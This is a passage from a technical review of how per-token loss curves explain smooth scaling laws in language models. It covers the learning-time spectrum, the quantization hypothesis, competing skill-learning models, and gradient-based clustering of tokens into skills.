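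The slope of this curve is a bell-shaped pulse, (Δλ/4) sech²(λ(*a* − τ)/2), where sech is the hyperbolic secant. Its peak is at τ, and the area under it is Δ. For an invented token with a final level of 1 nat, a drop of 4 nats, a learning time of 20,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.5 per thousand steps:

| Training step | Loss (nats) | Rate of fall (nats per thousand steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.97 | 0.01 |
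| 16,000 | 4.52 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 24,000 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 1.03 | 0.01 |

Such a token contributes to the fall in average loss for about ten thousand steps and hardly at all before or afterwards.

#### Rebuilding the average curve

The rate at which average loss falls is the average of all the tokens' pulses. Wang and colleagues simplify this by replacing the separate pulses with a single average one, *g*, centred on each token's learning time. They call the distribution of learning times *p*(τ) the learning-time spectrum. The rate of fall is then approximately

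rate at *a* = ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*a* − τ) dτ.

This operation, called a convolution, adds up copies of the pulse, one for each token, placed at its learning time. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and learning a token lowers its loss by 0.2 nats in the period before its learning time, 0.6 in the period of its learning time and 0.2 in the period after. If 20 tokens have learning times in period 2, 13 in period 3 and 10 in period 4, the total loss in period 3 falls by 20 × 0.2 + 13 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 13.8 nats, or 0.0138 nats per token.

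The rebuilt curve closely followed the measured one in all three experiments. The number of tokens learned at a given time fell roughly as a power law, with many learned early and progressively fewer later. Wang and colleagues conclude that this distribution of learning times determines the shape of the scaling law. They also used the learning times to choose training text, which made the loss fall faster.

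Wang and colleagues explain the spectrum by proposing that language contains patterns at many levels of complexity. Suppose each level has twice as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern occurs a quarter as often and takes four times as long to learn. The patterns at each level then cover half as much text as those at the level below, so training four times as long halves the share of text still to be learned, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Wang and colleagues' own version counts patterns without weighting them by how often they occur, although average loss depends on occurrences. They did not measure the growth factors in real text, so the power law in learning times is so far an observation with a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

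### What the fitting guarantees

Some of the agreement between the rebuilt and measured curves would appear regardless of how the tokens behaved. A sigmoid has four adjustable parameters per token, enough to follow most declining curves fairly well, and the average of a million fair fits will usually be a good fit. The learning times also come from the same losses that the reconstruction has to match. The slope of the average loss is always the average of the individual slopes, so if many tokens' losses drop around step 50,000, the average must fall quickly there too.

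The similarity of the pulses also comes partly from the sigmoid fit. Every sigmoid has the same bell-shaped slope apart from its height and width, and fitting one to a curve that has no step will still return a learning time. Fitting sigmoids to loss curves that drift steadily downward with random jitter, then aligning the curves at their fitted midpoints, will produce an average with a drop in the middle, because the fit tends to put the midpoint where the jitter happened to go down.

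The fitting doesn't guarantee that tokens learned late have the same kind of drop as tokens learned early. If late drops were half as large, counting learning times would overstate the late fall in loss by a factor of two. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found very similar average pulses across the groups, which is the substantive finding in the reconstruction.

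Across seven kinds of text, the median drop ranged from 97% to 105% of the overall median, and the median sharpness from 84% to 114%. Code had the largest and sharpest drops, and English knowledge text had the smallest and most gradual. The average pulse for each kind of text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average pulse, but this is limited evidence by itself because cosine similarity doesn't depend on height. Two pulses of the same shape would score 1 even if one were twice as tall.

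The overall median drop was 0.815, which in nats corresponds to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 2.3, a modest change for something described as learning a token. The fits probably leave out the very beginning of training, because an untrained model has a loss of around 11 nats on nearly every token, and a typical token would show a much larger drop if the curve began there. The spectrum seems to describe what happens after the model has learned rough word frequencies.

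#### Evidence beyond the fits

Repeated runs are better evidence that the steps are real. Wang and colleagues trained their step-axis model three times and show tokens whose losses drop at about the same point in each run. Chang and colleagues found the same in a much smaller model. A stronger check would use the learning times from one run to line up the losses from another. Jitter specific to one run would then average out, and any remaining drop would be real.

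Wang and colleagues also controlled task difficulty by training small transformers on arithmetic expressions with 1 to 10 operations and 23 possible answers. When all lengths were equally common, the models learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line. The absence of a power law supports the claim that the mix of difficulties shapes the average curve. The losses on single answers did fall in clear steps, from near chance to near zero. But unlike predicting a word in a novel, each of these problems has exactly one right answer and one rule for finding it.

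#### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The models in all three main experiments were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, whereas dense models use all of them. If training changes which experts handle a token, that change alone might make the loss on the token jump.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on dense models with 19 million parameters, about one-fifteenth the size of the smallest model in the main analysis, trained on 3 billion tokens. The rebuilt rate of fall matched the measured rate with an *R*² between 0.955 and 0.988 for four combinations of training text and tokenizer. So the method doesn't depend on a mixture-of-experts architecture, at least in very small models.

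*R*² is also a weak test of the reconstruction late in training, where the rarest and hardest tokens matter most. If the rate at which loss falls shrinks a hundredfold during training, nearly all the variation in that rate comes from the early, steep part, so the reconstruction could be wrong by half near the end and *R*² would hardly change.

### What models learn late

Wang and colleagues compared the average learning time of different groups of tokens in the 300-billion-token run. On average, the model learned tokens from books, scientific papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and knowledge-oriented text, followed by reasoning text, questions with answers and, finally, code.

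Models also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need a long context later than those that need a short one. The study measured the context a token needs by shortening it until the model lost more than 10% of its predictive performance. Average learning time rose steadily with the length required, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. This extends Chang and colleagues' result for contexts of up to 128 tokens, where length had only a small effect after they accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability.

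Text that is learned late can still end up easy to predict. Chinchilla had a lower loss per byte on code than on any other part of the Pile, even though code is learned latest on average here. Much of a program repeats names and follows strict rules, and a model that has learned these can predict it very well.

The order may also depend on the training mixture, since a model trained on little code will take longer to learn it. Wang and colleagues, whose corpus came from a company's own training data, mention its balance as one possible reason why Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones. To separate difficulty from exposure, one could train on equal amounts of each kind of text, or plot progress on each kind against the number of tokens of that kind the model had been trained on.

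These results partly support both views of what drives the loss. Rare tokens include names and obscure terms that a model may have to memorize, while long contexts, reasoning text and code seem to depend more on learning structure. But the groups overlap, because code is full of rare identifiers, and a token that needs 300 tokens of context may need them only to copy a name. Average learning times also don't show how much each group contributes to the late fall in loss. To measure that, one would have to add up the loss reductions for all tokens in the group over a given stretch of training.

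### Steps or power laws?

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reached a different conclusion about single tokens. It tracked per-token validation losses in OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of text. The curves were noisy and had no obvious common shape, though a power law approximated a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed a clean power law only when it was taken over enough tokens.

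According to both papers, the scaling law for average loss needn't hold for each token. They differ on whether the individual curves have a common shape. Wang and colleagues compared curves from three runs and rejected the idea that single tokens follow power laws, whereas the OLMo-2 study found many tokens that do, at least approximately.

The finding about averaging can't distinguish between two ways individual tokens could be learned. Each token's loss could follow a power law with random noise, or it could drop in a single step at its own time. The average would become cleaner with more tokens in both cases, because the noise would cancel in the first and the steps would blend in the second.

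#### Why the studies may differ

Some of the contrast could come from how the researchers chose their examples. Wang and colleagues' larger set of curves shows five "high-signal" tokens from each of ten stretches of training. Such a rule will favor tokens with clean steps over noisy or gradual ones. The researchers' fits cover all the tokens, but a good average fit doesn't show how many individual tokens have a clear step.

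A sudden drop in a token's loss looks gradual when it is measured at only a few widely spaced checkpoints. If the measurements begin after the token's main drop, they cover only the slow improvement that follows, which a power law may describe well. A token that depends on several skills could have several small drops, which noise would blur into a smooth decline.

Even the scale of the horizontal axis can change the answer. Wang and colleagues' sigmoid is a function of *a* itself. A sigmoid in the logarithm of *a* has the form 1/(1 + (*a*/τ)^λ), which for large *a* is almost exactly a power law. The two curves in this example have the same midpoint and the same slope there:

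| Training so far, as a multiple of the learning time | Part of the drop still to come: sigmoid in steps | Part of the drop still to come: sigmoid in log steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| 8 | Less than 0.001% | 1.5% |

Around the midpoint, the two tokens are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Long afterwards, the first has stopped improving, while the second still contributes a little to the fall in loss. If most tokens are like the second, a large part of the late reduction in loss could come from small gains on tokens that the model "learned" long before.

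#### A test

Deciding between the two accounts would require following the same tokens through several runs, with closely spaced checkpoints from the first steps. One would fit three curves to each token's losses in some of the runs: a single step (a sigmoid), a power law that levels off at a floor, and a curve with several steps. Each fitted curve would then predict the token's losses in a run left out of the fit. A curve that follows the noise in one run would predict another run badly. Testing on a left-out run also removes the sigmoid's advantage of having four parameters to the power law's three.

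The runs should not be averaged before the comparison, because a token whose loss dropped suddenly at step 40,000 in one run and at step 50,000 in another would show a more gradual decline in the average than in either run. The comparison should also weight each token by how much its loss fell. Suppose a single sudden drop best fits the loss curves of 70% of tokens, but the other 30% account for most of the total reduction. Most of the reduction would then come from gradual improvement, even though most tokens are learned suddenly.

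Wang and colleagues have released the losses of a million tokens from their 300-billion-token run, so other researchers can compare the three curves on checkpoints left out of the fit. To check whether the shapes repeat across runs, they would need the same data from other runs.

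## The quantization model: skills learned one at a time

Wang and colleagues traced the smooth fall in average loss to separate drops on single tokens, but they did not explain what a model learns when a token's loss drops. Three years earlier, Michaud and colleagues had proposed that it learns a quantum, an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks. A quantum could be, for example, the ability to recall a fact or carry out an algorithm, and learning it lowers the loss only on the tokens that depend on it. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts.

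The quantization hypothesis has three parts:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable list of quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, so its loss depends only on how many it has learned.
3. If one ranks the quanta from most to least used, the share of predictions that rely on the *k*th quantum falls as a power of *k*.

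### From use frequencies to a power law

In symbols, the share of token instances that rely on the *k*th quantum is

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. This is a steeper version of Zipf's law, with skills in place of words.

Two further assumptions make the average loss easy to calculate. Each token relies on only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the token's loss from *b* to *a*, with the same *b* and *a* for every quantum. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a loss of *a* on the tokens they cover and *b* on the rest:

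average loss = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the model still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately *n*^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)), so

average loss − *a* ∝ *n*^(−α).

The left side is the reducible loss. It follows a power law even though each token improves in one jump, and its exponent is 1 less than that of the use frequencies.

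The drops in loss need not all be equal. Michaud and colleagues also consider a case where a model without the quantum guesses the token from its overall frequency, and a model with the quantum predicts it perfectly. Rarer quanta then bring larger drops, and the reducible loss gains an extra term proportional to *n*^(−α) ln *n*. The curve still approaches the same power law as *n* grows, but it can do so slowly. With α = 0.083 and a million quanta learned, the loss would fall as if the exponent were only about 0.05, so the slope of the loss curve would be a poor guide to how often models use their skills.

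### Parameters, data and training steps

Researchers cannot count the quanta in a language model directly, so to compare the theory with scaling laws, they have to assume how the number of quanta depends on things they can measure.

| What limits the model | Assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | Every quantum takes up the same number of parameters | *n* ∝ *N* | α |
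| Training tokens, *D*, read several times | The model needs the same number of examples to learn any quantum | *n* ∝ *D*^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |
| Training steps, *S*, always on new text | The time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often text uses it | *n* ∝ *S*^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |

Suppose a model needs 100 examples to learn a quantum. A text of *D* tokens contains about *Dp*ₖ examples of the *k*th quantum, so the last one the model can learn is the *n*th, where *Dp*ₙ = 100. Since *p*ₙ is proportional to *n*^(−(α+1)), *n* grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)). For training steps, the assumption is that a skill used half as often in text takes twice as long to learn, as with rare words under gradient descent.

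The quantization model therefore predicts that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found the predicted order, with 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, and the model predicts 0.25 for data when the exponent for parameters is 0.34. But when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same runs, the exponent for data rose to about 0.37. Michaud and colleagues, who wrote before the refit, compared exponents from many studies and found them too inconsistent to support or contradict the model.

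### Which tokens supply the late gains

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters on the six smaller Pythia models, leaving out the seventh and largest because it did not fit the curve. If α is 0.083, doubling the number of quanta cuts the reducible loss by about 5.6% (2^(−0.083) = 0.944). Halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.083)), which would require about 4,200 times as many parameters or, if data is the limit, about 8,500 times as much text.

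The same exponent determines how often text uses each quantum and how many tokens are still waiting for theirs:

| Quanta learned | How often text uses the last one | Tokens whose quantum is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 token in 150 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 54% |
| 1 million | 1 in 40 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 70 billion | 17% |

Suppose a model goes from one million quanta to two million. Loss falls by the full *b* − *a* on about 1.7% of tokens and doesn't change on the rest. The model had already learned the quantum for about 70% of tokens, and it still lacks the quantum for about 28%. The tokens that improve rely on a million different new skills, so each skill helps with one token in about 59 million on average.

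Kim and others sorted tokens by word frequency, which is different from how often text requires the skill needed to predict them. "Paris" is a common word, but predicting it can require knowing an obscure fact. Predicting a rare surname that appeared earlier in the text may require only copying, a skill models use all the time.

The late quanta would also be very hard to find individually. Pythia's test losses cover about 10 million tokens, and with α at 0.083, each quantum beyond about the 280,000th would occur less than once on average in that many tokens.

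All these figures depend heavily on the exponent. Michaud and colleagues describe the mean loss as a power law, which amounts to assuming a floor of zero. If α were 0.34, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with a floor, doubling the number of quanta would cut the reducible loss by 21%, and halving that loss would take only about eight times as many quanta. The late gains would still come from rarely used skills, but a model with a million quanta would lack the right one for less than 1% of tokens instead of 30%.

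### A task made of separate skills

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues designed a task in which the skills and their frequencies are known. The task uses parity, which is 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has 100 data bits and 500 control bits, of which exactly one control bit is on. That bit selects one of 500 subtasks, and the correct answer is the parity of three data bits specific to that subtask. The network must learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses. The subtasks occur with power-law frequencies, with α set to 0.4.

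The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped towards zero. The networks learned the common subtasks first and the rare ones later, so the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Wider networks learned more subtasks, as did networks trained on larger datasets, which ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The order was less regular across networks of different widths, possibly because their random starting values influenced which subtasks they learned.

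This shows that smooth scaling can arise from many sudden drops. It doesn't show that language works the same way, because a partial rule usually helps in language but not in a parity task. A network that has found two of a parity's three bits still performs at chance, since the third bit reverses the answer half the time. A language model that has learned only to predict that a noun comes next can already raise the probability of the right noun.

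Even on this task, the exponents did not match the theory exactly. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask grew as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. This alone would raise the prediction only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the formula assumes infinitely many subtasks, whereas a network here reaches nearly zero loss once it has learned all 500.

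The exponent for data was also too high when α was small. The number of subtasks the networks eventually learned grew about as fast as predicted. But the researchers measured the loss at the point in training where the average test loss was lowest, and the networks learned some subtasks only after that.

### Tokens that need one quantum or many

In the parity task, the loss on each subtask is either high or close to zero. Pythia's losses on individual tokens don't divide that way. Most fell at several model sizes, but Michaud and colleagues also found some that dropped at a single size and hardly changed otherwise.

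They borrow two terms from genetics for this. A monogenic trait, such as cystic fibrosis, depends on one gene, while a polygenic trait, such as height, depends on many. In the same way, a monogenic token relies on one quantum, and a polygenic token relies on several. Here is an invented example for the word "Warsaw" in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw":

| What the model has learned | Probability of "Warsaw" | Loss (nats) |
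|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.00001 | 11.5 |
| A place or a date follows "born in" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| The name suggests a European city | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Where Marie Curie was born | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If models acquire these pieces of knowledge at three different sizes, the loss on "Warsaw" falls in three steps. With more pieces and smaller steps, the curve would look smooth.

The power law can still hold for polygenic tokens if each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount regardless of what else the model knows. The average loss is then still a sum over the missing quanta, each weighted by how often text uses it. But this assumption may fail for tokens like "Warsaw". A model that knew Curie's birthplace could give the word a probability of 0.8 without the two more general pieces of knowledge. Learning the birthplace therefore lowers the loss by 3.7 nats for a model that already has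 the other two and by 11.3 nats for a model that has neither. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may depend on one another and suggest a branching hierarchy as a possible replacement for the simple ranked list.

#### Is the hypothesis testable?

Polygenic tokens make the hypothesis hard to refute with loss curves alone. A curve measured at seven model sizes can drop at most six times, so any curve that never rises can be attributed to six or fewer quanta. If more model sizes revealed a smoother curve, one could assume more quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might explain the gradual curves more simply.

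Rising losses are harder to explain. In the simple model, learning a quantum can never make a prediction worse, but Xia, Chang, Mircea and their colleagues all found many tokens whose loss rose during training. The theory could let a quantum help some tokens and harm others, as induction heads did when they improved predictions of "Dursley" and worsened those of the first "Mrs Potter". But with enough such quanta, it could reproduce any set of loss curves.

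The hypothesis is easier to test on groups of tokens. If a hundred tokens rely on the same quantum, their losses should all drop at the same point in training, and should do so again in a second run. Disabling the part of the network that implements the quantum should raise the loss on those hundred tokens and few others. Neither result would be likely if each token improved gradually for its own reasons.

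Repeated runs at one model size would also help test whether skills are discrete. Suppose a size is just large enough that half the runs learn a certain skill. If the skill is discrete, the losses on a token that is hard to predict without it should form two clusters, one high and one low. If models can learn the skill by degrees, most of the losses should lie in between.

The claim about order has some independent support. Xia and colleagues found that tokens that had stopped improving in a small OPT model had also stopped improving in larger ones, as one would expect if all models learn skills in roughly the same order. The power law in how often skills are used needs separate evidence, which Michaud and colleagues looked for by grouping tokens according to the gradients they produce.

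### Skills that compete during training

The assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency suits gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which partly makes up for rarity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, tested the assumption by training a small network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

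They explain it with a simpler optimizer that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down. Before the network learns either skill, the common skill has the larger gradient and determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient almost vanishes, so the rarer skill determines the direction, and the steps are as large as before.

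The Domino model is the extreme case, in which a network learns one skill at a time and every skill takes equally long, however rare it is. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training steps, so the exponent for steps is α, the same as for parameters. (The α in *Physics of Skill Learning* is α + 1 here.) Liu and colleagues point out that equal exponents agree better with the refitted Chinchilla values of about 0.34 and 0.37, but they don't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

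For Pythia, the two theories make similar predictions. With α at 0.083, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, and the Domino model predicts 0.083. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 from Pythia's training curves, so the loss fell more slowly than either theory predicts.

Both theories also have a problem if skill frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*, the plain form of Zipf's law, because α is then zero and so is the predicted exponent for parameters. The Geometry model, also by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem. It represents each skill as a direction in the network's parameter space, and the skill's level as the distance the network has moved in that direction. When there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap, so progress on one skill improves or worsens others.

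In simulations with 1,000 skills and plain Zipf frequencies, the Geometry model's loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.34. This equals Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, but one match from a simulation is weak evidence. The power law also broke down at around 600 dimensions, where the loss fell suddenly as the network came close to having room for every skill. Liu and colleagues don't expect this sudden drop in current language models, which they believe are too small to learn all the skills that text requires.

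The Geometry model offers a natural explanation for rising losses. In the simulations, some skills fell below random guessing because their directions conflicted with those of more common skills. Skill levels also change continuously, so the loss on the same token can fall gradually, fall suddenly or rise.

| Model | How long a skill takes to learn | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for training steps |
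|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Inversely proportional to its frequency | α | α/(α+1) |
| Domino | The same for every skill | α | α |
| Geometry | Depends on the optimizer and on overlap with other skills | Larger than α | Depends on the optimizer |

When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask parity experiment with different Adam settings, both exponents changed. Under the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to fall between the predictions of the quantization and Domino models. An exponent therefore depends on the training method as well as the skill frequencies, so one can't infer those frequencies from a loss curve without knowing how the optimizer affects the learning of rare skills.

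The power law in the loss may not come from how often skills are used. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial languages whose sentences come from layered grammatical rules. Making some rules much more common than others produced a power law when the task was to classify sentences, with an exponent that depended on the rule frequencies. But the exponent for next-token prediction depended only on the layered structure. If natural language is like this, a power law in the loss is not evidence that skill use follows a power law. The result concerns the amount of training data, as does the theory that derives the exponent from how quickly correlations in text weaken with distance.

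*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a mathematical model of data that allows both discrete and continuous learning. Under some conditions, the data splits into separate subtasks with power-law frequencies, as in the quantization model. Under others, a single connected structure dominates, and a network improves by approximating it more and more closely. Both cases produce power laws, so the average loss doesn't show which one applies.

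### When text runs short

In the quantization model, parameters and data separately limit how many quanta a network can learn. If a network has room for a million quanta but its training text has enough examples to learn only 100,000, enlarging the network does not lower the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula instead adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

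Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two ideas in models that read the same limited text many times. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the training separately for each of the 20 combinations. The benefit of having more text grew with model size, which the additive formula can't reproduce. They also fitted a formula based on the quantization model:

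loss = *E* + (*A*/*N* + *B*/*D*^(1/(1+α)))^α.

*D* is the number of distinct tokens, and *E*, *A*, *B* and α are fitted constants. The expression in brackets stands for 1/*n*, so too few parameters or too little data limits the number of quanta. A second version, which Xu and colleagues call SoftQ, adds a constant that controls how sharply one limit takes over from the other.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Typical error on all 20 results (nats) | Typical error on the 400-million-token results, predicted from the rest (nats) |
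|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quantization | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The quantization formula was about twice as accurate as the additive one, despite having one fewer constant, and SoftQ was more accurate than both. The three formulas ranked in the same order on a separate set of runs by other researchers.

These results are good evidence that parameters and data limit the same thing. They are weaker evidence for discrete skills, because the formula would be the same if *n* measured some continuous quantity that grew with parameters and data at these rates. The fits also can't determine the floor precisely. SoftQ's estimate is 0.306 nats per token, whereas the estimates for Chinchilla were 1.69 and 1.82. The texts and tokenizers differ, but ordinary web text is unlikely to be as predictable as 0.306 implies. Since a lower floor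 usually goes with a smaller exponent, the fitted α is uncertain too.

According to the formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of training text. With plenty of text, the extra parameters let the model learn skills that a smaller model had no room for. When text is scarce, the model lacks skills because it has seen too few examples of them, and only new text can supply more examples.

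### Facts and rules on the same curve

A model can produce the same power law by pure memorization. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that stores every item it meets together with its label. When an item comes up again, the learner gives the stored label, and when an item is new, it gets the answer wrong. The expected error after *D* examples is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)^*D* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)^*D* + …,

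where *p*ₖ is the frequency of the *k*th item. Each term is the probability that the next item is the *k*th one and that the learner has never seen it. An item that makes up one in a thousand examples has a 37% chance of being missing from the first thousand and less than a 1% chance of being missing from the first five thousand.

If the frequencies are proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)), the error falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). The quantization model predicts the same exponent for data, although the learner here never generalizes. Most of the remaining errors are on items with a frequency of around 1/*D*, which are expected to appear about once in the training data so far. If there were instead a fixed number of equally common items, the error would fall exponentially.

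Michaud and colleagues describe Hutter's theory as arguably the closest earlier work to their own. Their version requires many examples of each quantum instead of one, which makes the loss curve vary less between training sets. It also extends the idea to the number of parameters.

The average error of the parity networks also falls roughly as a power law, but they learned rules, while Hutter's learner only memorizes items. A string of 100 bits can take 2^100 values, so nearly every test string was new, and memorizing the training strings would not have helped. A quantum can be either a memorized fact or a general rule, so we can't tell from the quantization model which of the two drives the fall in loss.

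The quantization model gives some reason to expect rules to come early. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers. A model that has learned to add can handle all of them, while a memorized sum such as "2534 + 7261 = 9795" helps only where that exact sum appears. If addition and a single memorized sum took up the same number of parameters, a model that learned its quanta in order of usefulness would learn addition long before most of the individual sums. Rules with many uses would then account for more of the early reductions in loss, and isolated facts for more of the later ones.

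But a procedure for addition probably takes up far more parameters than a single memorized sum, so the assumption that all skills take up equal capacity may fail in the cases where it matters. Some rules, such as the syntax of an obscure programming language or the metre of an old verse form, also apply to very little text, and a model might learn them later than a common fact like the capital of France.

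## Finding skills in a model's gradients and loss changes

The quantization model ranks skills by how often text requires them, but it doesn't identify them. To find skills, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by how a language model predicts them, and only then looked at what the tokens in each group had in common. Testing a model on a handwritten list of skills, such as closing brackets and adding numbers, would miss every skill the researchers hadn't thought of.

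### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Their method uses the gradient of the loss on a single token, a list of numbers that gives the loss's sensitivity to each parameter. If a model uses the same part of its network to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. Here is an invented example with only three parameters:

| Prediction | Gradient |
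|---|---|
| "4" after "1, 2, 3," | (3, 4, 0) |
| "8" after "5, 6, 7," | (4, 3, 0) |
| "time" after "Once upon a" | (0, 0, 2) |

The first two gradients are 16 degrees apart, and the third is at right angles to both. Grouping by angle would put the two counting tokens together, even though the correct tokens differ.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters:

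1. They chose 10,000 tokens from the held-out part of the Pile on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of more than 90%.
2. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers.
3. They scaled all the gradients to the same length and measured the angle between every pair.
4. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, divided the tokens into 400 clusters with small angles inside each one.
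5. They read the tokens in the clusters to see whether they shared a skill.

Michaud and colleagues used only well-predicted tokens because a model that predicts a token badly may have no skill for predicting it. They also expected well-predicted tokens to rely on a single quantum more often than other tokens do. The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if every token is monogenic, meaning that it relies on a single quantum. They call this assumption "likely unrealistic".

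#### What the clusters contained

Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. One contained predictions of many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence. Most clusters, however, contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognizable reason. Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". A more abstract cluster contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

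Gradients should group predictions of the same token even if the model made them in different ways. The training signal that flows back through the network starts from the correct token's output vector, so two predictions of "time" share part of their gradient.

In early experiments, the method also failed to group together tokens that could be predicted by copying, the skill that induction heads carry out. Michaud and colleagues then excluded any token that had already appeared in the context after the same two tokens, partly because copying is so common that it might have crowded out other skills. But copying is also one of the few skills whose mechanism researchers understand fairly well, and a reliable method should have found it.

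#### The sizes of the clusters

If the clusters correspond to quanta, each cluster's size should reflect how often its quantum is used in text. Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that a cluster's size should be proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.083.

The measured sizes depend on the number of clusters chosen, and there is no obvious right number. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers, plotted size against rank for each, and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest cluster, the slope was about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with −1.083.

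It is also compatible with very different accounts of scaling. With a slope of −1.24, halving the reducible loss would take about 18 times as many quanta, instead of about 4,200 times.

The method made a larger error in a test on the parity task, where the researchers knew the frequencies. It returned a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4, which made the sizes look more equal than they were. If the same thing happened with Pythia, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

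The choice of tokens also affects the cluster sizes. The theory concerns how often each quantum is useful in all text, but the clusters contain only tokens that a very small model already predicts well, excluding most that can be predicted by copying from earlier text. Skills that this model lacks can't appear at all, and a skill that usually helps with harder tokens will look rarer than it is.

### More tokens and no fixed number of clusters

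Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped 780,000 tokens with a related method. They repeatedly nudged the parameters of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model around their trained values and measured how closely each token's loss varied with changes in each attention head. This gave every token a list of numbers, one per head, to compare with those of other tokens.

Their clustering algorithm starts from one token and looks for a group whose tokens have many close neighbours inside the group and few outside it. It then removes that group and starts again. It found 510 clusters this way, without anyone having to choose the number in advance.

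Some clusters separated different uses of the same token, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis. Others joined different tokens with the same function, such as the letters "h", "u" and "y" when they stood for variables after a multiplication sign. Clusters that join different tokens are better evidence of shared skills than clusters in which every correct token is the same.

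The number 510 isn't a count of the model's skills. The algorithm rejects the dense central mass of tokens because it has no clear boundary, and different boundary settings would move the edges of the clusters. When Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model should have more skills, so the number probably fell because the measurements became noisier or because more skills overlapped on each token. The original 510 groups stayed fairly well separated in the larger models, which suggests that they reflect something in the text.

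Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, named the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the names. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. As another check, the researchers compared the clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. About half of the clusters (259) had a match. The others could be spurious, or they could be skills that the autoencoders missed. The autoencoders also came from a different model, with 70 million parameters.

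The cluster sizes don't show how common each pattern is in ordinary text, because the sample contained 60,000 tokens from each of 13 sources. A cluster of mathematical symbols would be much larger in this sample than in a collection of mostly web pages.

### Grouping tokens by how their loss changes

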